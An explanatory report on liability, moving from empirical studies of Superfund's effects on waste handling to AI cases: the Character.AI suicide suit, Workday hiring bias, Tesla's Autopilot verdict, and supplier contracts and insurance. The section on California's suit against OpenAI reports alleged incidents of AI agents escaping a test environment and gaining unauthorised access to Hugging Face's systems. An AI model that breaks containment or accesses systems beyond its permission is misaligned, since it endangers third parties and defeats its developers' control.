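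The insurers' argument is weak for a company that controls its own waste, because care makes a leak less likely even though it does not excuse the company after one. The argument is stronger for a company that shares a landfill with fifty others, since it may have to pay for their waste however carefully it packs its own. Such a company can still respond by keeping its waste on its own site. Alberini and Austin cite a 1989 handbook's figure that producers managed over 95% of hazardous waste on their own sites. Large companies often did so because they hoped to monitor it better and avoid badly run waste facilities.

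### Spills in states with strict liability

Superfund took effect nationwide all at once, and the EPA spill records that economists have used begin only in 1987, so researchers cannot use them to compare spills before and after the law. Contaminated sites are poor evidence too, because many result from disposal practices that companies gave up long ago.

State laws offer a better comparison. Most states passed their own versions of Superfund for sites that did not qualify for the federal program. Under these laws, 27 states imposed strict liability in 1987, and 40 did by 1995. The others relied on negligence. Companies in every state still faced the federal law, so comparing states can measure only what a state's law added to it.

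In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1998), Alberini and Austin counted spills of acids, ammonia, chlorine and several solvents at fixed sites such as factories from 1987 to 1995. They adjusted for each state's number of factories and mines, its hazardous waste output, and features such as population density that might affect how many spills people report. States with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than other states.

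Once Alberini and Austin accounted for the kinds of industry in each state, the difference disappeared for solvents but remained for ammonia and chlorine. Analysing the two groups of states separately, they then estimated that a state with an average number of factories would have 9.5 acid spills a year under strict liability and 10.9 under negligence, which is not a statistically significant difference. But strict-liability states had more factories. With each group's actual number of factories, the estimates were 15.6 under strict liability and 11.9 under negligence.

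A state with many spills has more reason to pass a strict law, so simply comparing states could make a useful law look harmful. Alberini and Austin tried to correct for this in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*. They counted people injured in chemical spills instead of the spills themselves, because the records of how much had escaped were too incomplete to use.

Without the correction, strict-liability states had more than twice as many injuries as similar states that used negligence. When Alberini and Austin controlled for permanent differences between states, the gap shrank to about 40%, but strict liability still appeared to increase injuries.

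To make the correction, Alberini and Austin first estimated how likely each state was to have strict liability in a given year, using the previous year's spills and injuries, the state's waste sites and industries, and its residents' education and voting. This model correctly predicted whether a state had strict liability 79% of the time. They then used the estimated likelihood instead of the actual law to explain injuries. This reversed the result, and in the corrected estimate a state with strict liability had about half as many injuries as a comparable state without it.

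The published version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) concludes that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases. An intermediate version with the same title (Austin and Alberini, 2001) states that this result holds provided that the analysis treats a state's law as a response to its spills.

So the conclusion depends heavily on the correction, which works only if the factors that predict a state's law are not connected with injuries in some other way that the model leaves out. This is doubtful. For example, states with less educated populations were less likely to adopt strict liability. If their factories were also more dangerous for other reasons, the method would credit strict liability with safety it did not produce. Alberini and Austin suggest in *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon* that states without strict liability may have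 had fewer resources for dealing with environmental problems, which could bias the result in the same direction. Some bias may run the other way, since states with many past injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability and may simply have remained dangerous.

The 1999 version has other weaknesses. Injuries in a typical strict-liability state fell by about 10% in the five years after it adopted the rule, but that figure does not account for nationwide trends. Alberini and Austin also had to use a substitute for the standard errors (measures of statistical uncertainty) that the two-step method calls for, because their software did not produce them. And injuries from a sudden release of chlorine differ from the slow groundwater contamination common at sites on Superfund's priority list.

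On balance, the later paper is better evidence than the earlier one because it addresses the most serious flaw in the comparison. Its results make it plausible that strict liability reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

### Whether risky work moved to small firms

Both sets of results differed for small and large plants. In the 1999 analysis, a 1% increase in the number of plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with a 1.24% increase in injuries in strict-liability states, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, a 1% increase in the number of larger plants was associated with a 1.73% increase, and the number of small plants had no clear effect.

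One explanation is that small firms took less care because they had too little money to pay for a serious accident, as Shavell's judgment-proof theory predicts. Another is that large companies handed their most dangerous work to small ones. Alberini and Austin describe a well-known example from before Superfund. In 1973, Allied Chemical hired a small company run by two of its former employees to make the pesticide Kepone. The small company discharged Kepone into Virginia's James River and covered its own plant in pesticide dust. It faced a $3.8 million fine but was worth only $32 and never paid.

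Alberini and Austin changed their minds about how commonly risky work shifted to small firms. Their 1998 paper presents evidence against a widespread shift. The ratio of small to large plants was about the same in states with and without strict liability, and small plants' share of the total rose only from 67% to 70% between 1987 and 1995, while many states were adopting strict liability. The 1999 paper nevertheless concludes that the shift appeared to be fairly widespread. The 2001 and 2002 versions more cautiously suggest that small firms may have specialised in riskier work, but that the law had not necessarily increased their number.

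The later position fits the evidence better. A large company can give dangerous work to existing small firms, so the work could have shifted even if the number of small firms stayed steady. But statewide totals cannot show that any particular job moved. They also cannot identify judgment-proof firms, because the studies measured size by the number of employees at a plant, and a plant with 15 workers may belong to a rich company.

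### When parent companies gained protection

Akey and Appel studied a related problem, in which a parent company keeps risky operations in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary cannot pay for a cleanup, the government may try to collect from the parent. Before the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *Bestfoods*, federal appeals courts disagreed about when the government could do this. The decision imposed one rule on all of them, so Akey and Appel could compare regions where the law had changed in different ways.

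| Federal appeals courts | When a parent was liable as an operator before 1998 | Effect of *Bestfoods* on parents |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits | It had the power to control the subsidiary | Much more protection |
| First, Second, Third and Eleventh Circuits | It actually controlled the subsidiary | Much more protection |
| Other circuits | Only if the court could disregard the legal separation between the companies, for instance because of fraud | Little change |

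Akey and Appel used the reports that plants file each year with EPA on their releases of toxic chemicals, covering 1994 to 2003 and nearly 7,000 parent companies. They looked mainly at releases to the ground, which include leaks and spills as well as waste that a plant puts in landfills or injection wells. About half of the plants were in regions where parents gained protection, and the other half served as the comparison group. Their main comparison was between plants with the same parent, one in a region where the law had changed and another where it had not. They also allowed for nationwide changes in the use of each chemical.

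In the five years after the decision, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their ground releases by 5% to 9% relative to the comparison group. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents.

Plants became 15% to 17% less likely, relative to the average rate, to report changing their equipment or production processes in ways that would reduce pollution. The data show only whether a plant made such a change, not how much it spent. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they did less to prevent it, not because they produced more.

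Several checks suggest that the court decision caused the increase. Releases in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1998. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from *Bestfoods*, did not increase their releases. Releases to air and water, which Superfund enforcement does not focus on, showed no clear change. The increase came from subsidiaries with poor records of paying their suppliers on time, which makes sense because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay.

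The subsidiaries' finances may also have weakened. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents had less reason to keep their subsidiaries solvent once they were less likely to have to pay for the cleanup. Akey and Appel could not establish, however, that more subsidiaries went out of business.

The study includes thousands of plants but compares only a small number of regions, because each court's rule covered a whole region. The result held when Akey and Appel removed each region in turn, and when they used only plants in neighboring states on either side of the legal divide. *Bestfoods* also gave the government a new way to hold parent companies liable in the comparison regions, by showing that the parent itself had run the polluting operations, so part of the gap could come from greater care in those regions. And more pounds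 of waste in a landfill do not always mean more contamination, since a well-run landfill may contain the waste.

Still, this is the best evidence that Superfund liability affects care. Plants handled their current waste differently once their parent companies were less likely to have to pay for it later. But this is evidence only about liability for current conduct. Plants in both groups faced strict, retroactive and usually joint liability throughout, so the study measures the effect of no longer having a solvent company to pay for a plant's liabilities. It cannot show how much pollution Superfund prevented overall.

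### Avoiding land and borrowers

Liability can also lead a company to avoid anything that might connect it to a contaminated site. Chang and Sigman's work on the government's recovery of cleanup costs shows why this can happen even when a property's buyer and seller both know about the contamination.

*An Empirical Analysis of Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases* (Chang and Sigman 2010, published in 2014) compared what the government had spent at each site with what it got back through settlements and trials. The government recovered an average of 32% at sites with one defendant and 66% at sites with more than one. The expected recovery rose from 32% with one defendant to 43% with two and about 52% with three or four, and further defendants made less difference.

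This pattern would be expected under joint and several liability. But with more defendants, one company's insolvency is also less likely to limit what the government collects. Chang and Sigman acknowledge that some of the increase might therefore occur under several-only liability too. The increase persisted when they accounted for how many defendants were firms and how many had faced claims at other sites, both of which may indicate ability to pay.

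The pattern matters for land sales because selling a contaminated property can add the buyer as a defendant without releasing the seller. Suppose the government will spend $1 million on a cleanup and the present owner is the only liable party. At the average rates, the owner expects to pay $320,000. After a sale, the buyer and seller together expect to pay $430,000. They can shift the extra $110,000 between them by adjusting the price, but they can't eliminate it. If the land is worth only $80,000 more to the buyer than to the seller, the sale will not happen.

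*The Effect of Joint and Several Liability Under Superfund on Brownfields* (Chang and Sigman, 2005) sets out this theory. (Brownfields are sites that are harder to redevelop because they may be contaminated.) A sale can also raise the two parties' combined legal costs and shift some of the bill from other companies at the site to them. The same logic applies to any decision that adds a defendant. For instance, a factory might haul its own waste because hiring a specialist would give the government another company to sue. That could increase the risk of a spill if the specialist would have been more careful.

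The 2002 exemption for buyers who investigate a property first reduces this problem, because a buyer who is sure of qualifying adds no defendant.

Lenders had a similar reason to avoid polluted sites, because a bank that foreclosed on one risked liability as its owner. In 1990, the Eleventh Circuit went further in *United States v. Fleet Factors*, holding that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances to be able to influence how the borrower handled hazardous waste.

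A bank that supervised a borrower's waste closely was creating evidence of its own involvement, which weakened any incentive that liability gave it to insist on safer practices. It was safer for the bank to stay out of the borrower's decisions about waste, or not to lend to such borrowers at all. In 1996, Congress protected lenders that could influence a property's management but did not take part in it, and let them foreclose if they then tried to sell the property promptly. It is unclear how many borrowers had lost credit by then, or whether they were the dangerous ones.

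### Separating strictness, joint liability and retroactivity

Companies under Superfund face strict liability, joint and several liability and retroactive liability at once, which makes it hard to tell which rule changes their behavior. Comparing state laws helps only a little, because 34 of the 40 states with strict liability in 1995 also had joint and several liability. Alberini and Austin's estimates may therefore reflect both rules.

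*Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land* (Sigman 2009) separates the effects of the two liability rules on land markets, but not on care. Between 1989 and 2000, some states adopted or dropped one rule without changing the other. Sigman used these changes to compare prices and vacancy rates for industrial property in cities across the country.

Joint and several liability lowered industrial land prices in central cities by 16% to 26% in Sigman's main estimates. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant after accounting for local economic conditions. Joint and several liability also raised vacancy rates by roughly 40%, equivalent to an increase from 10% to 14%. Neither effect appeared in the suburbs, where land is less likely to be contaminated. Strict liability had no detectable effect on prices and did not raise vacancy rates.

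The result for strict liability can be consistent with Alberini and Austin's finding that it reduced accidents. Land prices depend partly on how carefully earlier owners handled their waste. If most of them fell short of the standard of care courts now apply, they would be liable under negligence too, so strict liability would add little. Accidents depend on how carefully firms behave now, when the choice between the two rules may matter more.

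None of these studies isolates the effect of retroactive liability on how careful firms were. Federal liability for old waste applied in every state throughout the periods they cover, so they had no comparison group of firms without it. A proper test would compare how companies handle a substance before anyone regulates it, depending on whether they expect retroactive liability.

Sigman points out that developers respond to the rules they expect in future as well as those in force. Those expectations are hard to observe. If developers expect different states' laws to become more alike, a comparison of current laws will understate the effect of a permanent difference.

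## Court cases against AI makers, their suppliers and their customers

American courts have only begun to decide who pays when several firms contribute to a harmful AI product. The best-known case about a supplier's liability settled before trial. A suit over hiring software is still in its early stages, Tesla is appealing a jury verdict over a fatal crash, and California sued OpenAI only in November 2026.

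### A chatbot company and its alleged supplier

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October for strict product liability and negligence, among other claims. She argued that the app was defective because its characters imitated people and often insisted that they were real, and because it did not check users' ages.

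Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its two founders and Google. Google's spokesperson said that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not made the app or any part of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). Garcia alleged much closer ties, saying that the founders had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google began providing the startup with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024, six months after Sewell's death, the startup announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired the founders.

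The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), refused to dismiss the case against Google. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could make the defendant liable. Judge Anne Conway applied an older rule for companies that make parts of other companies' products. A component's maker is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

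- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The maker took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The maker of a component that isn't defective is generally not liable for harm from what its customer builds. A company that sells good steel does not have to check the design of every ladder made from it, because the ladder maker knows what load the ladder must carry and the steel company usually doesn't. The same reasoning protects sellers of other raw materials. Shell also escaped liability as a supplier in *Burlington Northern*, though the question there was whether it had intended to dispose of its pesticide.

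Judge Conway rejected part of Garcia's theory. If Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, Google had not supplied a component. The judge compared this to an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name company's label. The generic makers' choice to use the same words did not make the brand-name company a component supplier.

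But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the startup could not have built or run the app without Google's cloud services and specialised chips. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could amount to substantial participation. She contrasted them with a case in which a company had worked with a car maker on the design of its seats. That collaboration was not enough, because companies design most components to work inside a larger product.

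This reasoning is weakest when applied to computing power. Many AI companies rent chips from a cloud provider and could not operate without them, but the provider usually has no say in what they build. Conway partly dealt with this problem when she considered a separate claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which required Google to have known about the wrongdoing and given substantial help. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models as evidence that it knew. In considering whether Google gave substantial help, Conway stressed that it had allegedly tailored its services to the startup's needs. She distinguished this from a 2023 Supreme Court case about social media platforms that terrorists had used in the same way as everyone else.

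### What the Garcia ruling left open

Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts generally do not treat ideas or information as products. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction would be harder to apply to the clinic's patient assistant, because its harmful output was wrong information. The patient would have a stronger case arguing that the assistant lacked a check for drug interactions than arguing that its answer was false.

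There is also a dispute about whether strict liability suits AI at all. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that courts cannot know enough to weigh all the consequences of strict liability. He thinks it could discourage companies from offering systems that do much more good than harm, because the benefits are harder to see than the harms. Negligence would not avoid this problem entirely, since a court would still have to decide how much care was reasonable.

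Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment, so the companies could have raised the argument again later. She also found that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had released the app and could control its risks. But she treated them as a group on this point and did not ask how much control Google had, which would have mattered a great deal if a jury had later divided the fault.

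A court filing of January 7, 2026, showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, Duffy reported for CNN. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. JURIST reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it. Because the case settled, Garcia never had to prove to a jury that the app contained any Google technology, and the court never set Google's share.

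Google's relationship with Character.AI was also unusual. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes Character.AI as developed inside Google, spun out and then partly brought back. A developer that sells standard API access to thousands of customers has much weaker ties to any one of them.

### Whether a foundation model is a component

The component rule gives the patient in the clinic case two ways to argue that the developer is liable. The first is that the model was defective because its latest update had made it worse at spotting drug interactions. The developer would reply that no general-purpose model answers every medical question correctly, that its model was a sound component, and that anyone selling that component to clinics should have added a check.

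The outcome would depend on what a court expects of a general-purpose model. The update helps the patient's case because the previous version shows that the developer could have supplied a safer model. Her case would be weaker if the model had always made this mistake and every competing model made it too.

Her second argument would be that the developer took a substantial part in building the assistant. The developer runs the model on its own servers and produces every answer, so it is involved for much longer than a company that ships a car seat. But it provides the same service to every API customer. If courts follow Conway's distinction between tailored and generic services, ordinary API access probably won't count as substantial participation. The patient would have a better case if the developer's engineers had helped to choose the training conversations or design the assistant's instructions.

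Holding developers liable for taking part in a customer's design could discourage them from giving useful help. A developer that advises a medical customer on safety creates evidence that it took part in the design, which makes it harder to argue that it only supplied a component. Courts could reduce the problem by treating safety advice differently from design work, but in practice the two overlap.

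If the model is open-weight, the developer probably took no part in the integration. But the modifier runs the developer's weights inside the product, so the model is more plausibly a component than the published know-how in *Garcia* was. The patient could still argue that the weights were defective when the developer released them.

The rule works worst when the harm comes only from the combination of the update and the modifier's training. The developer's component would not be defective, and the developer would not have helped integrate it. The modifier would be liable for making a defective product but might not have enough money to pay.

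Botero Arcila (2025), in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, starts from the same law on components and raw materials and proposes a more flexible approach. She argues that courts should consider:

- the relative expertise of the firms
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which the system is used
- whether the supplier should have foreseen particular uses and risks
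- how far each firm took part in the outcome that caused the harm

These factors fit the clinic case better than a test of whether a part was defective, but they do not all favour the same party. The developer knows most about the model, while the modifier knows more about clinics. Retraining the model would protect every customer's patients, but connecting the assistant to the clinic's medication records might prevent this particular mistake at less cost. The developer could easily foresee that people would ask medical questions, though perhaps not that a clinic would answer them without a nurse. A court could reasonably hold all three firms liable or only the modifier and the clinic, so a developer would find it hard to plan for its liability under this approach. A jury could still use the same factors to set percentages once it had found several firms liable.

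### A software vendor as the employers' agent

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, an applicant, sued the company, alleging that its AI-based recommendations disadvantaged people because of their race, age or disability. Federal employment discrimination laws mainly cover employers, and Workday had not been considering hiring him itself, so Mobley argued that it was liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In July 2024, a federal court in California let him proceed, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

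Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that under the three federal statutes in the Workday case, an employer's agent, meaning someone who acts on its behalf, can itself count as an "employer". The court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, by the law firm Akin, notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's AI had allegedly automated. A vendor whose software only stored applications would be much harder to sue on this theory.

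The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these statutes, supported Mobley's theory. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the court wanted, in part, to avoid loopholes in liability. Without the agency theory, an employer might say it had relied on the software in good faith, and the vendor might say it had never employed or rejected anyone.

Agency depends on the vendor's role in the decision, so Mobley does not have to show that Workday supplied a defective component. The theory adds the vendor as a possible defendant without excusing the employers. It does not easily extend to the developer of a foundation model used in the vendor's screening tool, because employers delegated the screening to the vendor and not to the developer. A patient suing over the clinic's assistant could not simply use the same argument either, because it rests on statutes that extend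 an employer's duties to its agents.

Mobley still has to prove discrimination. In May 2025, the court preliminarily approved a collective action on the age claims, which lets other applicants join and could cover millions of people. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let applicants bring this type of claim, HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, although the California court rejected it in a 2017 case. If an appeals court agreed with Workday, the age claims could fail without a decision on agency.

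Later orders have mostly concerned the details of Mobley's pleadings. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the court's order of March 6, 2026, changed little. The law firm Duane Morris reports that the court denied most of Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the third amended complaint.

### How a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial.

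Tesla said that McGee alone was to blame and that it had never intended Autopilot to replace an attentive driver. But Tesla had also made bold claims about the system, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

Florida generally uses several-only liability in negligence cases, including those about products, so Tesla owed only its own percentage of the compensatory damages.

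| | Benavides family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss found by the jury | $59.0 million | $70.0 million | $129.0 million |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |

Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million, less any credit for McGee's settlement. Instead, the plaintiffs could get compensation for McGee's $86.4 million share only through that settlement, and few drivers could pay close to that amount.

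The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Because these damages punish especially bad conduct, the jury did not reduce them by McGee's share of the fault. They brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, nearly twice the loss the jury had found. If Tesla gets the punitive damages overturned on appeal but the rest of the judgment stands, the plaintiffs will receive a third of their loss from Tesla, plus whatever McGee paid.

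Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and Tesla's supporters filed briefs in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, and notes that the jury put most of the blame on the driver. In U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups also object to a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry.

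The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. The effect depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would cut the punitive award by $72 million, but three times the whole loss is $387 million, which would leave the award unchanged.

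The verdict shows that a user's obvious carelessness does not necessarily excuse the company that made the product. A modifier could therefore face a large share of the blame even if a clinic had ignored the modifier's manual. The verdict is less useful for judging developers and deployers, because Tesla made both the car and Autopilot, so the jury did not have to divide fault between two firms.

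The case also shows how much a victim may depend on a company's own records. Tesla denied that certain data from the crash existed, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve it. In October 2025, the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, Electrek reports. Without such data, a jury has little basis for assigning 33% of the fault rather than some other share.

### California's case against OpenAI

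California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a security incident at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unidentified defendants. Bonta alleges that in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days.

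Bonta says the incident was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the incident days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. A public nuisance is roughly an activity that unreasonably endangers the community. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking civil penalties. The complaint's title does not mention damages, so a win for California would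 not necessarily compensate Hugging Face.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to other companies with the same problem may be a weak defence, since a whole industry can be careless. But it could help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably.

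The case is only weeks old, and Bonta has yet to prove his allegations. It is also simpler than the clinic case because OpenAI trained the models, ran the test and controlled the environment, leaving no separate modifier or deployer to share the blame. If the same agents had escaped from a customer's systems, the court would have to consider who had chosen the safeguards and who could have stopped the agents.

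### Why there is so little precedent

Lawyers can cite Conway's treatment of Google or the agency ruling against Workday, but a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district. A jury's percentages have even less legal weight. The 33% in the Tesla case reflects the evidence about one crash and does not set a standard share for makers of driver-assistance systems.

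Settlements keep many of these questions from reaching an appeals court. In September 2026, Tesla confidentially settled another Autopilot case before trial, over a 2023 crash in California that killed the driver and badly injured his brother. The judge had already ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and had let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go forward, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla had also settled a case about a pedestrian's death that June. A company with many similar cases has good reason to settle one it might lose, because a bad ruling on appeal could raise the cost of all the others.

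Tesla's appeal in the Benavides case could produce a binding decision, but it may not address how to divide liability. The briefs filed in July concentrate on punitive damages and on what safety features a car maker must provide. Even if the Eleventh Circuit ruled on the 67–33 split, it would apply Florida law, on which the Florida Supreme Court has the final word. Some state lawmakers have proposed dividing liability between developers and deployers by statute.

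## How supplier contracts and insurance move the loss

A business that builds on a foundation model must first accept the developer's terms, which largely determine how the two firms split the cost if the product later hurts somebody. Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes with business customers to private arbitration, which is another reason courts have decided so little about how to divide liability.

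### What business customers agree to

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, each side can generally recover from the other no more than the customer paid in fees over the previous 12 months. The cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and does not promise accurate answers. The customer has to judge whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first, and must warn its own users to check factual claims.

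OpenAI set a similar cap in the May 2025 version of its services agreement. The version dated January 2026 keeps the cap and its main exceptions, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Google Cloud's cap is also 12 months' fees.

The main exception is for indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's liability. The developer and the customer each give one, but the two differ in scope.

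| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on what either firm owes the other | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, customer's payments, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Promise about quality | None | Service will broadly match its documentation |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
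| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its inputs, or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies | Those related to its applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |

Google Cloud also offers indemnities for intellectual property claims, such as a copyright suit over training data or generated text. None of these promises covers a patient's injury, and even the copyright cover has gaps. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude a model's output from the indemnity if the customer modified it or combined it with another company's product, as many modifiers do.

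Restrictions on use can move more of the risk to the customer. Under OpenAI's service terms, its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Its May 2025 agreement also barred customers from processing protected health information unless they signed a separate healthcare addendum. In October 2026, Google Cloud extended its restrictions to bar customers from using AI agents for high-risk activities, ConductAtlas reports. A customer that breaks such a rule may lose its own protection, and under the Anthropic and OpenAI terms it may also have to cover the developer's losses.

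### Following a $10 million claim

Suppose a chain of clinics builds the patient assistant itself, using a developer's API, and has paid the developer $200,000 in fees over the past year. The assistant tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. The patient suffers a brain haemorrhage and permanent disability, and sues both firms. The court puts the loss at $10 million, finds the developer 40% responsible and the chain 60%, and applies joint and several liability.

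If the patient collects the full amount from the chain, ordinary contribution rules would let the chain recover $4 million from the developer. The cap could reduce this to $200,000, so the chain would bear $9.8 million of the loss.

Whether a liability cap limits contribution claims depends on its wording. Anthropic's cap covers any damages related to its terms, including damages in tort (the law of civil wrongs). OpenAI's 2025 cap covered liability "under the Agreement", so a customer could argue that contribution comes from tort law and falls outside the cap.

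The cap also protects the customer. If the patient collects from the developer instead, the cap could reduce the developer's contribution claim from $6 million to $200,000. The developer would then bear $9.8 million, unless the chain's indemnity applies. That indemnity has no cap, so it would reimburse the developer for the full $10 million.

OpenAI's 2025 indemnity would probably apply, because the assistant is the customer's application. Anthropic's is narrower, but its definition of "inputs" includes whatever the customer's users submit, so Anthropic could argue that a lawsuit over an answer is related to the patient's question. The chain could reply that this reading would make customers cover almost every claim about a model's answers and make the rest of the clause nearly redundant. Courts also often require clear wording before they make one firm pay for another's negligence.

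| Terms that apply, and who pays the patient first | Chain's final loss | Developer's final loss |
|---|---|---|
| No contract terms, either firm | $6.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Cap only, chain | $9.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Cap only, developer | $0.2 million | $9.8 million |
| Indemnity, developer | $10.0 million | $0 |
| Indemnity, developer, but chain has only $3 million | $3.0 million | $7.0 million |

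The patient receives $10 million in every row, but under several-only liability an indemnity can leave the patient worse off. The developer would pay the patient its $4 million share, and the chain would owe $6 million to the patient and, under the indemnity, $4 million to the developer. If the chain has only $3 million and the patient collects it first, the patient gets $7 million in total. If the developer collects it first, the patient gets only $4 million. A bankruptcy court might put the patient first, but otherwise the developer's contract could reduce the patient's compensation even though the patient never agreed to it.

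### Why the patient can still sue

A contract generally binds only those who agree to it. The patient accepted neither the cap nor the indemnity, so neither is a defence to the patient's claim. The clinic could ask patients to accept terms on its website, but courts are often reluctant to enforce waivers of claims for physical injury. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has not accepted any terms. The warning that Anthropic requires customers to give their users is not a waiver, though a defendant might use it to argue that the patient was partly at fault for not asking a pharmacist.

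Superfund's liability section bars a liable party from transferring its liability to someone else by contract, but it allows parties to insure or indemnify each other. If a manufacturer sells contaminated land to a buyer who promises to pay for any cleanup, the government can still collect from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then enforce the buyer's promise, but it bears the cost if the buyer has gone bankrupt.

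The effect on the firms' incentives is harder to judge. An indemnity from a solvent customer removes most of the developer's financial reason to prevent injuries, even though the developer is still liable to the patient. This is one argument for a proposal to ban such indemnities in AI contracts.

### How insurers began to exclude AI

Liability insurance could help pay the chain's share. Suppose the chain has $3 million in assets and a $5 million policy, and no contract terms change its 60% share. It can pay the $6 million it owes in full. If the policy excludes claims involving AI, the chain is $3 million short, and that loss falls on the patient under several-only liability or on the developer under joint and several liability.

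Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers often paid for AI-related losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with "silent cyber" coverage. About twenty years ago, insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

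- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- **CG 40 48** excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and finished work.

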